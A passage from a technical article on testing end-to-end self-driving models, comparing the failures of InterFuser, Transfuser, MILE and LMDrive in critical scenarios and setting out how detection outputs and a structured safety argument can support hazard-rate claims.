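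(speed limit) × (time to clear the crossing) ≤ xₐ

(braking distance from the speed reached) ≤ x_f

The testers first measure the car's acceleration and braking, so they know that each test has a safe solution and that any crash is the software's fault. They concentrate on distances near the limits of what the car can physically do, and they run each test five times.

| Model | How it drives | Lane change | Crossing with traffic lights |
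|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Path, with a speed check against its predicted object map | Changes lane, sometimes crashes | Drives through red lights |
| Transfuser | Path from fused camera and lidar features | Always waits | Always waits |
| MILE | Control commands straight from the network | Always waits | Drives through red lights |
| LMDrive | Path from a language model | Always waits | Ignores red lights, sometimes leaves its route |

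All four failed, and none reliably waited at yield signs when it should have. Li and colleagues found overall failure rates comparable to those of the modular autopilots, although the end-to-end models also left the road or their route. The test doesn't isolate the effect of readable outputs, because the models differ in many other ways. Their top speeds were only 4 to 6.5 m/s, which may have hidden faults that appear at normal speeds.

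InterFuser is the most relevant case because its safety controller uses readable outputs, including traffic light state. It scored highest on all four ordinary CARLA benchmarks in the same study, but it ran between 0.11 and 0.69 red lights per kilometre. Transfuser, which has no such controller, ran at most 0.21 per kilometre. A readable output and a rule that uses it still need whole-system tests, because the output can be wrong and the rule can fail in practice.

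The critical behaviour tests also missed a fault. InterFuser and MILE did well in the traffic-light versions, where the light turns yellow as the car approaches, partly because they tended to drive on regardless of the light's colour. Simpler tests with a red light revealed this. An assessor with a log of InterFuser's predicted light colours could at least find out whether it had predicted the wrong colour or driven on despite predicting the right one.

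Every model also failed at least one test after passing a harder one. When InterFuser merged from a standstill with another vehicle 25 metres away, all runs were safe if a third, stationary vehicle was 40 to 200 metres beyond the merge. At 240 metres, with more room to stop, one run in five ended in a crash. Li and colleagues point out that critical tests can replace many easier ones only if the car behaves consistently. Adding an object can never weaken the braking in the controller that Pham Cong and colleagues tested, so engineers can prove this part of its consistency from the formula. For a planner that works from latent features, they would have to test the easier cases too.

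### Uses that need less proof

Intermediate outputs can make testing more efficient even if they can't reduce the number of encounters needed for a safety claim. The standard of proof for this use can be lower, because a wrong lead only wastes some of an engineer's time.

Testers can use detection errors to choose scenarios. They can search recordings for pedestrians whom the head detected late, rank these cases by the braking required, and turn the worst into closed-loop tests. They should also add scenes in which the head detected pedestrians correctly, or they will miss planners that ignore correct boxes. A set chosen this way is good for finding faults, but the rule of three doesn't apply to it because the encounters no longer represent ordinary traffic.

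After a failure, engineers can examine the model's bounding boxes to decide whether to investigate perception or the planner first, and then confirm the cause with an intervention.

For a new software version, engineers can rerun the heads on a fixed set of recordings and investigate any drop in accuracy before starting driving tests. A stable or better score isn't enough to approve the release, because the planner may have changed.

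Low confidence scores or flickering bounding boxes may reveal unfamiliar scenes, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, but these signals need testing as well. When Pham Cong and Ho used detection uncertainty to choose frames for high-resolution processing, the method did no better than choosing frames at random in any of their ten main comparisons. A team that uploads only scenes with uncertain detections from its fleet should therefore add a random sample, which can include objects that the network missed without any sign of uncertainty.

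### A model argument

Suppose a car's planner scores paths against an occupancy grid with a written rule, and a separate emergency brake uses its own radar. The manufacturer claims that, in daylight on dry roads at up to 50 km/h, fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle lead to a hazard. The argument could look like this, with invented limits and the higher multiplier of 4.1:

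| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The grid shows the pedestrian too late or too faintly in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters | About 4,100 independent labelled encounters without such an error | Few half-hidden people in the recordings, or many clips from the same streets |
| At most 5% of those errors lead to a hazard | About 80 natural errors, with the emergency brake preventing a hazard each time | Pedestrians whom both the radar and the grid miss |
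| With the pedestrian in the grid, hazards occur in at most 1 in 20,000 encounters | Analysis of the scoring rule, with measured limits on braking, delay and pedestrian speed | Latent features that alter the path after scoring, or no emergency stop among the candidates |
| The released car behaves as the analysis predicts | Closed-loop and track tests, and interventions on the grid | A hazardous run with a correct grid, or a software update without new tests |

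The whole-system tests in the last row check for mistakes in the analysis and the code. There can be far fewer than 30,000 of them because they don't have to establish the hazard rate by themselves. For UniAD, there would be no analysis to cite in the third row, so the manufacturer would have to run the full number of driving tests.

An assessor should refuse the following wording:

- "The car detects 99.9% of pedestrians, so it is safe around them." This leaves out hazards that follow a correct detection.
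- "The display shows why the car braked." Only an intervention on the trained model can support this.
- "Detection tests have replaced half of our driving tests." The manufacturer must name the rule or checker that bounds hazards after a correct detection, and supply the evidence for it.
- "The car passed the hardest case, so it will pass the easier ones." This needs proof that the planner is consistent, or tests of the easier cases.
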